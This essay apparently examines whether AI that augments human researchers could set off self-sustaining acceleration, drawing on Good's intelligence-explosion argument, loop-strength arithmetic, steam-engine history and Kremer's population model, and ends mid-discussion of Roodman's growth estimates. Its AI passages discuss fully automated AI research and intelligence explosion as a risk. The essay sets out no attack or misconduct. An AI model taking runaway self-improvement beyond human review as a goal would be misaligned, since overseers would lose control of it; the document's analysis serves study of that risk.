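# Whether AI that strengthens people could set off runaway self-improvement

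## What is being asked, and what would count as a runaway

Augmentation means using a machine to increase what a person can do while that person still does or directs the work, whereas automation means using a machine to do a task that no person does or directs. Artificial intelligence (AI) can do both, and the people it augments include the researchers and engineers who build AI. A better tool may help them make the next one sooner, and that one may help them again. Since the 1960s mathematicians, computer scientists and, more recently, economists have asked whether such a loop could become self-sustaining. Most of them had in mind machines that design machines without human help. A less familiar question is whether the loop could accelerate itself while people are still part of it, or only once they no longer are.

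Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the difference between augmentation and automation. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's codebase, and engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. If an engineer there asks Claude for a change to a training program, reads and corrects the result, and decides whether to keep it, that is augmentation. If the engineer instead lets Claude choose, test and install the change overnight without human review, that is automation, even though the model is the same and the change may be too. The difference lies in how people arrange the work, so nobody can tell from the 80 per cent figure alone which is happening. The Decoder gives a better clue, reporting that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic,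 the scarce input that limits output however plentiful the others are. If so, people are still involved, at least at the review stage.

Discussions of the subject often run three claims together:

1. AI helps with AI research.
2. Better AI helps more.
3. The process would keep speeding up even if nobody added people, chips or money.

The code at Anthropic is some evidence for the first claim. For the second, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of Claude models with human researchers at making research decisions. Models from 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64 per cent of the time. The third claim does not follow from the other two, because each model might help more than the last and still not help enough to offset the rising difficulty of the next improvement. A large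 uplift (how much faster or better people work with AI than without it) does not establish the third claim either. A tool that doubled everyone's speed and never improved would give a permanent uplift of 2x but no further acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues call the third claim self-sustaining acceleration, and only that deserves the word "runaway".

### One name for several things

People usually call all three claims recursive self-improvement, or RSI. A note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorts the usages. In all of them, what models can do feeds back into improving models. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for growth that is fully autonomous. The philosopher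 Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it most broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

The definition of RSI matters when reading company announcements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (by Favaro and Clark) defines RSI as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and adds that "we are not there yet". OpenAI, in a statement quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, sees "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. The two companies may agree on the facts but mean different things by RSI. A month before Anthropic's essay, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was seeing signs of AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, and called that RSI.

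The loosest and strictest senses are not much use for the question about people. Almost anything satisfies the loosest, while the strictest excludes by definition any loop that includes people, however fast it runs. But who does the work is a separate matter from whether the work accelerates. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report by Anthropic, METR objects that the company's argument overlooks substantial acceleration before full automation. Conversely, Cunningham and colleagues argue that even full automation of AI research would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration.

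### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

The converse point goes against the most famous argument in the field. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published it in 1965. In Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
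2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and therefore a better one than itself.
4. The better machine could do the same in its turn, and so on down the line.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Ord spells out the fourth step, which Good leaves unstated in the famous passage, as a chain in which the first AI makes a second and the second makes a third. The real gap in the argument comes after that step. Steps 1 to 4 give an endless series of better machines, but the improvements can add up to very little. Suppose that the first machine designs one 10 per cent better than itself, the second manages 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as the argument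 requires, but the series levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

The missing premise is that returns do not diminish too fast. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a version called the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the unknown quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment and sets out the opposing cases. The pessimistic case is that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for a steady gain in performance, and researchers make the easy discoveries first. An AI that reinvested its gains under these conditions would stall almost at once. The optimistic case is that human evolution does not seem to have needed exponentially more selection for each step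 up in cognitive ability. People have also never been able to use the gains from their inventions to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, but an AI could do something similar. Neither case settles the question, because the first generalises from particular kinds of search problem and the second from a single evolutionary history.

Good had been more cautious three years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he granted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. According to a note to the same essay, by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition concerns only speed, so a single burst of discovery that then petered out would meet it without being a runaway.

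### Vinge's other road

In the 1962 essay, Good also wrote that if the machines hit a ceiling, the main hope of an explosive development would lie in specially bred men and women of genius, who might find a way to remove the ceiling. Improved people would then be part of the self-improvement loop.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) made a less alarming version of this idea central to *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought it very likely "a much easier road" than AI alone, because human beings already embody solutions to the hardest problems of building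 a mind. Building up from people ought to be easier than finding out what people are and then building a machine that is all of that. He thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. The engineer Douglas Engelbart had begun a research programme on a related idea in 1962, in which his group would use the tools it built to build better ones.

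If Vinge is right, the question of runaway self-improvement applies to word processors, search engines and coding assistants as well as to autonomous machines. His argument gives a reason to expect that people with good tools will become very able but, like Good's, no reason to expect that each gain will make the next one easier. There is particular reason to doubt this here, because the tools improve from one round to the next while the people using them mostly don't. Vinge recognized a similar problem in his account of how the singularity might fail to arrive, in which hardware stops improving because people cannot automate the complexity of the design work. Estimating how much a fixed human part slows such a loop requires formal models.

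The partnership may also be temporary. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) argued for close cooperation between people and computers, but thought it would probably not last, because machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of the functions then reserved for it. If so, a loop made of people and tools has a limited time in which to become a runaway.

### Loop strength

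The premise about returns can be stated in terms of a measurable quantity called loop strength. This is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when the current level rises by 1 per cent, including all feedback. The level can be the efficiency of AI software, the power of an engine or anything else that improves, and the pace is the amount added to it per year. The growth rate is the pace divided by the level, just as an interest rate is the year's interest divided by the balance.

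Write A for the level and suppose that the pace equals A raised to some power r, with the outside inputs held fixed. The growth rate is then A to the power r − 1, and r is the loop strength. Let the level rise from 1 to 4:

| Loop strength (r) | Pace at level 1 | Pace at level 4 | Growth rate at level 1 | Growth rate at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 100% a year | 50% a year |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 100% a year | 100% a year |
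| 1.5 | 1 | 8 | 100% a year | 200% a year |

The pace goes up in every row. Someone working in the first row's world would correctly notice that each year brought larger improvements than the last, even though the growth rate had halved. With a strength of exactly one, growth is exponential, so the growth rate stays constant. Growth accelerates by itself only when the strength is above one. The level reaches 4 after two years in the first row, about 1.4 years in the second and one year in the third. By the end of the second year, the level in the third row is, in theory, infinite.

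Some economists, including Cunningham and colleagues, use the term "intelligence explosion" only for capability that becomes infinite in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen, since something will stop the real process first. He also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time, for instance when A grows at a pace equal to A times its own logarithm. A runaway in the sense of self-sustaining acceleration requires only that the growth rate keep rising.

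Most real loops have several links. To combine them, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the links along each loop, then add up the loops. In an invented example, software that is 1 per cent more efficient makes an AI model 0.5 per cent more capable, and a model that is 1 per cent more capable speeds up software research by 0.6 per cent. That loop contributes 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If existing software also helps researchers directly, with a strength of 0.4, the total is 0.7, which is below one, so the growth rate will fall. Because the strengths multiply, one very weak link is enough to make the whole loop weak. Strengths can also change over time, and a process may stay above one for a while, then drop below it when it meets a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

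How fast events move depends on the loop's strength and on its generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to go round the loop and begin helping to make the next. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons from a splitting atom arrive late. If the multiplication had not depended on these late neutrons, the same factor would have doubled the total every tenth of a second. The comparison with AI needs care. Physicists call such a reaction self-sustaining because the neutrons go on multiplying, but they multiply at a constant rate, which is a loop strength of one in the table's terms.

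### Why fast growth proves little

Almost every technology has some feedback, so finding a loop is not surprising. Farmers grow the food that feeds plant breeders, and engineers design chips on computers that contain chips. Cunningham and colleagues remark that, on the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement could describe almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. They also report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the measured strength of the feedback is well below one, so steady progress has needed ever more research effort.

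Speed is also poor evidence, because outside inputs can make a weak loop look exactly like a strong one. An outside input is something the loop needs but does not produce, such as researchers' time, fuel or chips. In the earlier row with a strength of 0.5, the pace might also be proportional to the number of researchers. If their number doubles while the level goes from 1 to 4, the pace at level 4 is 4 instead of 2, and the growth rate stays at 100 per cent. If their number quadruples, the pace is 8 and the growth rate doubles to 200 per cent. A chart of the level would then look the same as one for a loop with a strength of 1.5 until the hiring stopped.

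AI progress could be very rapid whether the self-improvement loop is weak or strong, because the inputs to AI development are already growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, that the supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Their rough calibration puts the loop's present strength below the threshold for a runaway, but the uncertainty is wide. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

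Older loops are easier to judge, because their outcomes are known. The same four questions apply to a steam engine, a chess program or an AI laboratory:

1. What returned to the start of the loop? It might be a better tool, but it might also be money, knowledge or more people, and each of these works differently.
2. How strongly did it return? Where nobody has measured the loop strength, one can still ask whether progress kept its pace after the outside inputs stopped growing.
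3. What had to come from outside? A loop that depends on fuel, chips or skilled workers can go no faster, in the end, than their supply allows.
4. How did the process end, or where does it stand? Returns may have fallen, an input may have run short, or the technology may have come up against a physical limit. In a loop that is still running, the growth rate may be rising, steady or in decline.

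## Steam engines and machine tools

Steam engines and machine tools literally strengthened people. Engines took over lifting and turning from people, horses and water wheels, and lathes guided a cutting edge more steadily than a hand could. Engineers then used both to make better engines and lathes. Steam engines are easier to judge, because from the 1760s engineers recorded how much work an engine did per unit of coal.

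### Coal, iron and engines

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, built his engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down, and this pulled up the pump rods at the other end of a rocking beam. An earlier steam pump by Thomas Savery could raise water only 40 to 60 feet, whereas miners could lengthen Newcomen's rods to suit the depth of the mine.

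Within thirty years there was a complete loop, most of which Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, traces:

1. Engines drained coal mines, so miners could dig deeper and raise more coal.
2. Coal fed the engines. Baked into coke, it also smelted iron, as at Abraham Darby's works at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire.
3. From the early 1720s Coalbrookdale cast engine cylinders in iron, which was cheaper than brass and made larger cylinders practicable.
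4. Larger cylinders made more powerful engines for the mines. Around 1742 Coalbrookdale probably also put up an engine of its own, to pump water back to a water wheel.

The third link mattered because the pressure on Newcomen's piston could never exceed that of the atmosphere. The simplest way to get more power was to widen the piston, and doubling the power took a cylinder about 40 per cent wider. The historian Donald Cardwell, whom Nuvolari quotes, wrote that the limit was "set by the size of cylinder you could cast, bore and transport". Better iron-working eased this limit by making larger cylinders possible.

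Steam engines did help make more steam engines, but they supplied only a small share of Britain's power. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, uses estimates by the historian John Kanefsky in which steam supplied 5,000 of the country's 85,000 horsepower in 1760, and 35,000 of 170,000 in 1800. Water wheels supplied most of the rest. An ironmaster who wanted to make more engine cylinders in 1760 depended far more on water power than on Newcomen's steam engines.

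The loop also weakened the motive for improving the engine. Newcomen's design wasted fuel because each stroke heated the cylinder and then cooled it again, but fuel at a coal mine was so cheap that the waste hardly mattered. The people with most reason to want a better engine were therefore those with no coal of their own, as in Cornwall, where the mines produced copper and tin, and coal came by sea from Wales. *Engineers and inventors*, a history of the Cornish mines by Cornish Mining WHS, counts five Newcomen engines there in 1727 and only about 20 in 1740, and lists the tax on sea-borne coal among the causes of this slow growth. Parliament later refunded the tax on coal that mines used for pumping. Engines then arrived "in great numbers", according to *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (Pole, 1844), and miners reopened workings that they had abandoned because of flooding.

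### Watt's cylinder and Wilkinson's boring mill

In 1765 James Watt, an instrument maker at Glasgow University, saw that no adjustment to Newcomen's design would stop it from wasting fuel. The cylinder had to stay hot to use little fuel, but it also had to be cold enough to create a good vacuum and give full power. His solution was to condense the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

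Watt's engine needed a much more accurate cylinder than Newcomen's. Newcomen's cylinders were rough inside, and he had sealed the gap around the piston with a leather disc covered by a layer of water. Watt closed the top of the cylinder and used steam instead of the atmosphere to push the piston. A layer of water would have carried off some of the heat he was trying to save, but without it steam leaked past the piston wherever the cylinder was uneven. He took out his patent in 1769, but the first full-size engines did not follow until 1776.

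In 1774, the ironmaster John Wilkinson developed a new boring mill. Its cutter sat on a stiff bar that ran through the cylinder and rested on a bearing at each end, so it cut a straight hole even where the casting was crooked. From then on, Watt could get cylinders that leaked very little steam.

The economist F. M. Scherer, in a passage that Nuvolari quotes, concludes that Watt's engine would have had at least moderate success without Wilkinson's mill, though less than it did have. He points out that Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton put up a few engines without Wilkinson's cylinders. Watt could also have kept the layer of water and accepted some loss of heat. The common claim that the mill made the engine possible is therefore slightly too strong.

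Good boring mills greatly improved the steam engine, but the engine did much less for the mills. It could supply power, which they could already get from water wheels. The mills had lacked accuracy, and to achieve it cylinder makers drew on skills the iron trade had acquired in casting and boring cannon. Without the demand for guns, Watt might have waited longer for an accurate cylinder.

### Lathes that made better lathes

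The return link was stronger in the machine shop. A lathe that cuts screws needs its own screw, a long threaded rod called the lead screw, to move the cutter along the work at a steady rate. Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay built an all-metal lathe of this kind. By changing the gears, he could use one lead screw to cut threads of many pitches and to make lead screws for other lathes. His workshop was part of both loops because he also built steam engines, and in 1807 he patented a compact one without the heavy rocking beam.

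However, such a lathe on its own only copies its lead screw. If the lead screw is off by a hundredth of an inch over a foot, every screw the lathe cuts has the same error, and wear and vibration add more. Lathes that only reproduced one another would become less accurate with each generation.

Lathes got better because skilled people corrected the errors. Maudslay compared his screws, corrected them by hand and kept the best. Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for him, described in 1840 a method of making a flat surface without a flat model to copy. The worker scrapes three metal plates until each fits both of the others. Two plates can fit each other when one bulges and the other is hollow, but all three pairs can fit only if every plate is flat. A patient worker with a scraper could therefore make a surface flatter than any other in the shop, and a lathe built on such surfaces made more accurate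 parts.

Customers were the other outside input. In a 1963 article on American machine tools between 1840 and 1910, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg observed that makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles needed much the same operations, such as drilling, turning and milling. A toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the next and use it in his own factory. Machine tools kept improving partly because new industries kept bringing new problems and the money to pay for solving them.

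It is hard to quantify how much each round of tools helped the next. Nuvolari calls the connection between machine tools and steam engines critically important and little studied, and has measurements for coal but none for this connection.

### The work in a bushel of coal

Mine engineers measured an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot by burning one bushel of coal. Nuvolari gives a rule of thumb that a duty of one million means the engine turned about 0.15 per cent of the coal's heat into useful work.

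| Date | Engines | Duty (millions) | Heat turned into work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1769 | Fifteen Newcomen engines near Newcastle (average) | 5.6 | 0.8% |
| 1772 | John Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine | 9.5 | 1.4% |
| 1793 | Seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall (average) | 19.6 | 3% |
| 1825 | Two rival high-pressure engines at one Cornish mine | 42 | 6% |
| Late 1820s | Best Cornish engines | over 80 | 12% |

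The averages for 1769 and 1793 come from Pole, who had no authenticated report for the 1793 figure but saw no reason to doubt it. Nuvolari gives 26 million for Watt's mature design, and 32 and 35 million for two engines in Cornwall in 1792. But Lean, who chronicled the Cornish engines and is quoted in Grace's Guide, could find no record that Watt's engines had achieved 26 million in practice. A good engine in a trial probably did far better than a typical engine. The Cornish figures are also somewhat inflated, because a bushel of coal weighed 94 pounds in Cornwall and 84 at Newcastle, and the Welsh coal used in Cornwall was better.

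Even so, the Cornish achievement was remarkable, and it came from a different kind of feedback loop, in which knowledge from existing engines improved later ones. In 1811 the mines' investors began paying for a monthly report, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which printed the duty, technical details and working procedures of the county's pumping engines. An engineer could see within weeks which designs were doing well and build on them in his next engine.

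Nuvolari explains in *Data for engineering design* why rivals agreed to this. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved anywhere in the district. Engineers worked for one mine after another, and a good figure in the *Reporter* was their best advertisement. They largely stopped taking out patents, and Cornwall's share of British steam patents dropped from 9.4 per cent before 1813 to 0.9 per cent between 1813 and 1852, when its engines led the country. Watt's patent, by contrast, was worded so broadly that he and Boulton could use it to obstruct competitors until it ran out in 1800. One of those competitors was Jonathan Hornblower, whose engine burned about as little coal as Watt's.

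If the loop had been speeding itself up, the duty's growth rate should have risen. Between 1769 and 1793 the average duty rose by about 5 per cent a year, then stayed at around 20 million until about 1810. By 1840 the best engines were reaching 90 million, again a rise of about 5 per cent a year, although the engineers of the second period started with a much better engine and had the *Reporter* to help them. After about 1846, Nuvolari finds, Cornish practice ran into diminishing returns. The comparison is rough, because it compares averages from different places with the best results in one county, but nothing in it suggests a rising growth rate.

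Part of the reason is physical. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the work obtainable from heat depends on how far the temperature falls inside the engine. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that any engine can turn into work is

(hot temperature − cold temperature) ÷ hot temperature,

with both temperatures counted from absolute zero. Suppose that steam enters at 150°C and leaves at 40°C. Counted from absolute zero these are 423 and 313 degrees, so the ceiling is 110 ÷ 423, or 26 per cent. An engine that already achieves 13 per cent can double its efficiency once more at those temperatures and no further.

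Better metalwork could raise the ceiling on efficiency, since stronger boilers hold hotter steam, but the gains were small for the effort. Crafts reports that the highest pressure in textile mills more than tripled between 1850 and 1900, from 60 to 200 pounds per square inch. Steam at those pressures is at roughly 150°C and 200°C, so with the same cold-end temperature the ceiling rose by about eight percentage points, from about 26 to about 34 per cent.

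### The long wait for growth

Growth accounting, which divides an economy's growth among its sources, gives an estimate of how much all this added to Britain's growth. For steam, Crafts adds two contributions to the growth of output per worker. One comes from the increase in engine power per worker, weighted by engine owners' share of national income, and the other from the falling cost of that power. A horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, at 1900 prices. Across the 9.66 million horsepower in use, the saving came to about £38 million, or 1.8 per cent of national output. Spread over forty years, that is 0.05 percentage points a year.

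Crafts makes the same calculation for each period and for railways, which at first depended entirely on steam:

| Period | Growth of steam horsepower per worker (% a year) | Stationary engines | Railways | Total from steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 3.9 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 4.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 5.2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
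| 1870–1910 | 3.9 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The last three columns give contributions to annual growth in output per worker, in percentage points. Steam added almost nothing during the classic industrial revolution, and less than half a point even at its peak. Crafts says there was "no equivalent to Moore's Law in the age of steam", meaning nothing like the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip.

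Crafts puts the lag between Watt's engine and steam's main effect at about 80 years. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), the published version of the study, puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt. Either figure fits the table, where the effect is greatest from 1850 to 1870, 81 to 101 years after Watt's 1769 patent.

Cost explains much of the delay. In a Lancashire cotton mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £13 by 1850 and £8 by 1870. For a long time many mill owners with a good stream had no reason to switch to steam, which only matched water power in 1830, at 160,000 horsepower each. Cheap steam power in the mills needed a boiler that could withstand high pressure, and the Lancashire boiler, which could, dates from 1844.

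Disbelief added to the delay. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer told the Institution of Civil Engineers that the Cornish figures must be wrong, because no engine could exceed a duty of 44 million under the theory of heat accepted at the time. The best engines had passed that figure years earlier. Carnot's analysis would have helped to explain how, but almost no one read it until the 1830s and 1840s.

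There was also a limit to how quickly engineers could learn from these machines. Rosenberg, whom Nuvolari quotes, argued that the merits and faults of complex, durable equipment often show only after long use. Cornish engines ran day and night under heavy strain, and changing one part commonly required unforeseen changes to others. Each cycle of improvement therefore included months or years of pumping, however fast the engineers could draw new designs.

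### A start, or a runaway?

The loops of coal, iron and machines may have helped to start the lasting growth of the modern world, and Nuvolari leans towards this view. Following the historian Carlo Cipolla, he ranks the change to coal and steam with the beginning of farming, and he writes that this change opened up "the potential for self-reinforcing economic growth". According to the estimates that Crafts uses, Britain's output grew by 0.6 per cent a year between 1760 and 1780, 1.7 per cent up to 1831 and 2.4 per cent from then to 1873. It was still growing by 1.4 per cent a year just before the First World War.

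The dates do not support the strongest form of this reading. The growth rate had nearly tripled by the early nineteenth century, when steam was contributing only one or two hundredths of a percentage point. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann found that inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. Steam did more to keep growth going after 1830 than to start it.

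Crafts's method counts cheaper power and more engines, but not the benefits that spread to other trades without payment, such as any gain in accuracy that toolmakers owed to work on engines. It also doesn't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam. Crafts thinks the unpaid benefits were negligible before 1850 and may have been considerable afterwards, when smoother-running engines made large factories more practical. Including them would probably raise the later figures most, making the lag more pronounced.

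The evidence better supports the other reading, that no engine or lathe set off a self-reinforcing acceleration. British growth did speed up for about a century, as a runaway would require, but then it levelled off and slowed. Whether the world economy had been accelerating for thousands of years is a separate question. Inputs from outside the feedback loop were also growing while British growth accelerated. Of the 2.4 per cent annual growth between 1831 and 1873, additional labour contributed 0.75 percentage points and additional capital 0.9. The remaining 0.75, which covers better techniques of every kind, was no higher over the next 25 years. Some of capital's contribution was feedback, because an industrial economy makes its own machines, but the additional labour came from outside that loop.

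The inventors and their backers also came from outside. Watt went into debt over his experiments. The industrialist John Roebuck paid off his debts in return for two-thirds of the future profits, then went bankrupt in 1773, and Boulton took over his share. Parliament extended the patent by 25 years, and Boulton looked for buyers beyond the mines. "The people in London, Manchester and Birmingham are Steam Mill Mad", he wrote to Watt in 1781, urging him to design an engine that could turn machinery. A better engine could help pay for such work and power the workshop, but it did not give Watt more hours in the day or help him think of the next improvement.

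## World population and invention

James Watt and his backers came from outside the loop of coal, iron and engines. Over a much longer period, though, technology may have produced its own inventors. Better farming fed more people, some of them had useful ideas, and those ideas helped feed still more people. This feedback has the best claim of any process in history to have been a runaway, and it may have lasted for thousands of years before it broke down in the 1960s.

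### Kremer's model

The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, worked out how such a loop should behave. Following Thomas Malthus, he assumed that population grows until the food supply limits it. Under that assumption, better technology increases the population rather than living standards. This fits the history that Jones (1999) describes in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, in which living standards hardly rose for thousands of years while technology and population grew.

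Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, so twice as many people would make twice as many discoveries. Everyone can benefit from all of them, because any number of people can use the same idea, unlike a field, which only one family can farm.

The rest is a short derivation. Write A for the level of technology and p for population:

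1. The amount of land is fixed, so doubling the number of people less than doubles the food. If a third of output is due to land, total output is A × p^(2/3), and output per person is A ÷ p^(1/3).
2. Population grows until output per person has fallen to the level at which births only just replace deaths. At that point p^(1/3) is proportional to A, so p is proportional to A³.
3. A 1 per cent improvement in technology therefore supports about 3 per cent more people, and population grows three times as fast as technology.
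4. Each person's inventions raise technology by the same small percentage a year, g, so technology grows at a rate of g × p.
5. Population therefore grows at a rate of 3g × p.

The growth rate thus doubles whenever the population does. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. The number of people added each year is the growth rate times the population, or 3g × p², so the loop strength is 2.

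### Testing it on the past

Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years. They show growth of 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, 0.073 per cent from then until 1600, and 2 per cent in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Population alone accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 per cent when he gave longer periods more weight. The fit was worst during disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests.

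This doesn't prove that more people caused faster invention. Technology might have sped up for some other reason and made population grow faster. To separate the two explanations, Kremer needed regions so isolated that inventions could not spread between them. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges, almost ending contact between five regions. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology by the time Columbus sailed.

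| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect on technology, the four regions that still had people would have had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

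There are only five regions, however, and they differed in more than size, for instance in which plants and animals their people could domesticate. The model also predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than the densities themselves. When Kremer set it to match the density of the Old World, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table.

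### Friday, 13 November 2026

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois had found the same pattern 33 years earlier without any economics. In the journal *Science* in November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot argued that fruit flies in a bottle compete for a limited supply of food, but people can talk to each other and cooperate against nature, so a larger human population may be better at keeping its members alive.

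They therefore let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The result was

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to one that the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026. Whenever the time left halves, the population doubles. When no time is left, the population is infinite, and 0.87 of the way through 2026 is 13 November, which happens to be a Friday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way.

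Kremer and others have taken the precise date as a joke, but it made good copy, as in Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). For decades the curve did rather well:

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | about 6 |
| Early October 2026 | 1,700 | a little over 8 |

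The actual population figures up to 1990 are Kremer's, and the figure for 2000 is a round number from DeLong (1998). For early October 2026, five weeks before the date of 13 November, the formula gives a population of 1.7 trillion. The real population is growing by about 1 per cent a year at most, so it will increase by fewer than 10 million by then.

The curve still seemed to fit long after the process behind it had changed. The mathematician Willms pointed out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the world's population was still slightly ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. By then the growth rate had been falling for a quarter of a century. The formula required growth of 2.4 per cent a year over the 1980s, but the actual rate was 1.8 per cent. The totals alone did not reveal this change because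 rapid growth after the Second World War had put the real population well above the curve, which took until the 1990s to catch up.

### Why the loop broke

World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). Kremer attributes the decline to rising incomes; war, famine and overcrowding did not cause it. In a fuller version of his model, the feedback loop between population and invention could itself have raised incomes.

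In the simple version, population adjusts at once to any improvement in technology. Real populations can't, because people can have and raise only so many children. While technology improved slowly, births kept up with it, so income per person didn't rise. But the loop made technology improve faster and faster, and eventually the supply of food and other goods grew faster than the population could, so income per person began to rise.

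At low incomes, more money means that more children survive, but at higher incomes parents tend to have fewer children. Kremer lists several possible reasons, including that education reduces family size and that when wages are higher, parents, especially women, give up more income to spend time raising children. Demographers call the change from large families to small ones the demographic transition. After it, economic growth raised living standards, and the number of inventors no longer grew in proportion to output.

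Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about science and economics, looked at the same break in economic data in *1960* (2019). He plotted how long the world economy took to double at different dates and found that the doubling time had been falling in a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century. He dated the end of that trend to 1960.

The loop stopped accelerating because one of its products, higher income, changed how people behaved, not because the world had run out of ideas or land. Growth continued, since there were still more people each year and a larger share of them could go into research. A rising share can replace a rising population for a while, but it cannot exceed 100 per cent.

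### One curve or several eras

Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked whether the acceleration might be continuing in another form. He looked at the value of everything the world produces, which he thought was a better guide to the world's capacity for invention than population. His equation makes the growth rate of output proportional to output raised to a power B, and adds random shocks to represent plagues, wars and lucky discoveries. The loop strength is 1 + B, so growth accelerates if B is above zero.

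*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) puts B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, based on estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent, and the loop strength is 1.55. When projected forward from 2019, the equation has output reaching infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years, with a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that this never happens.

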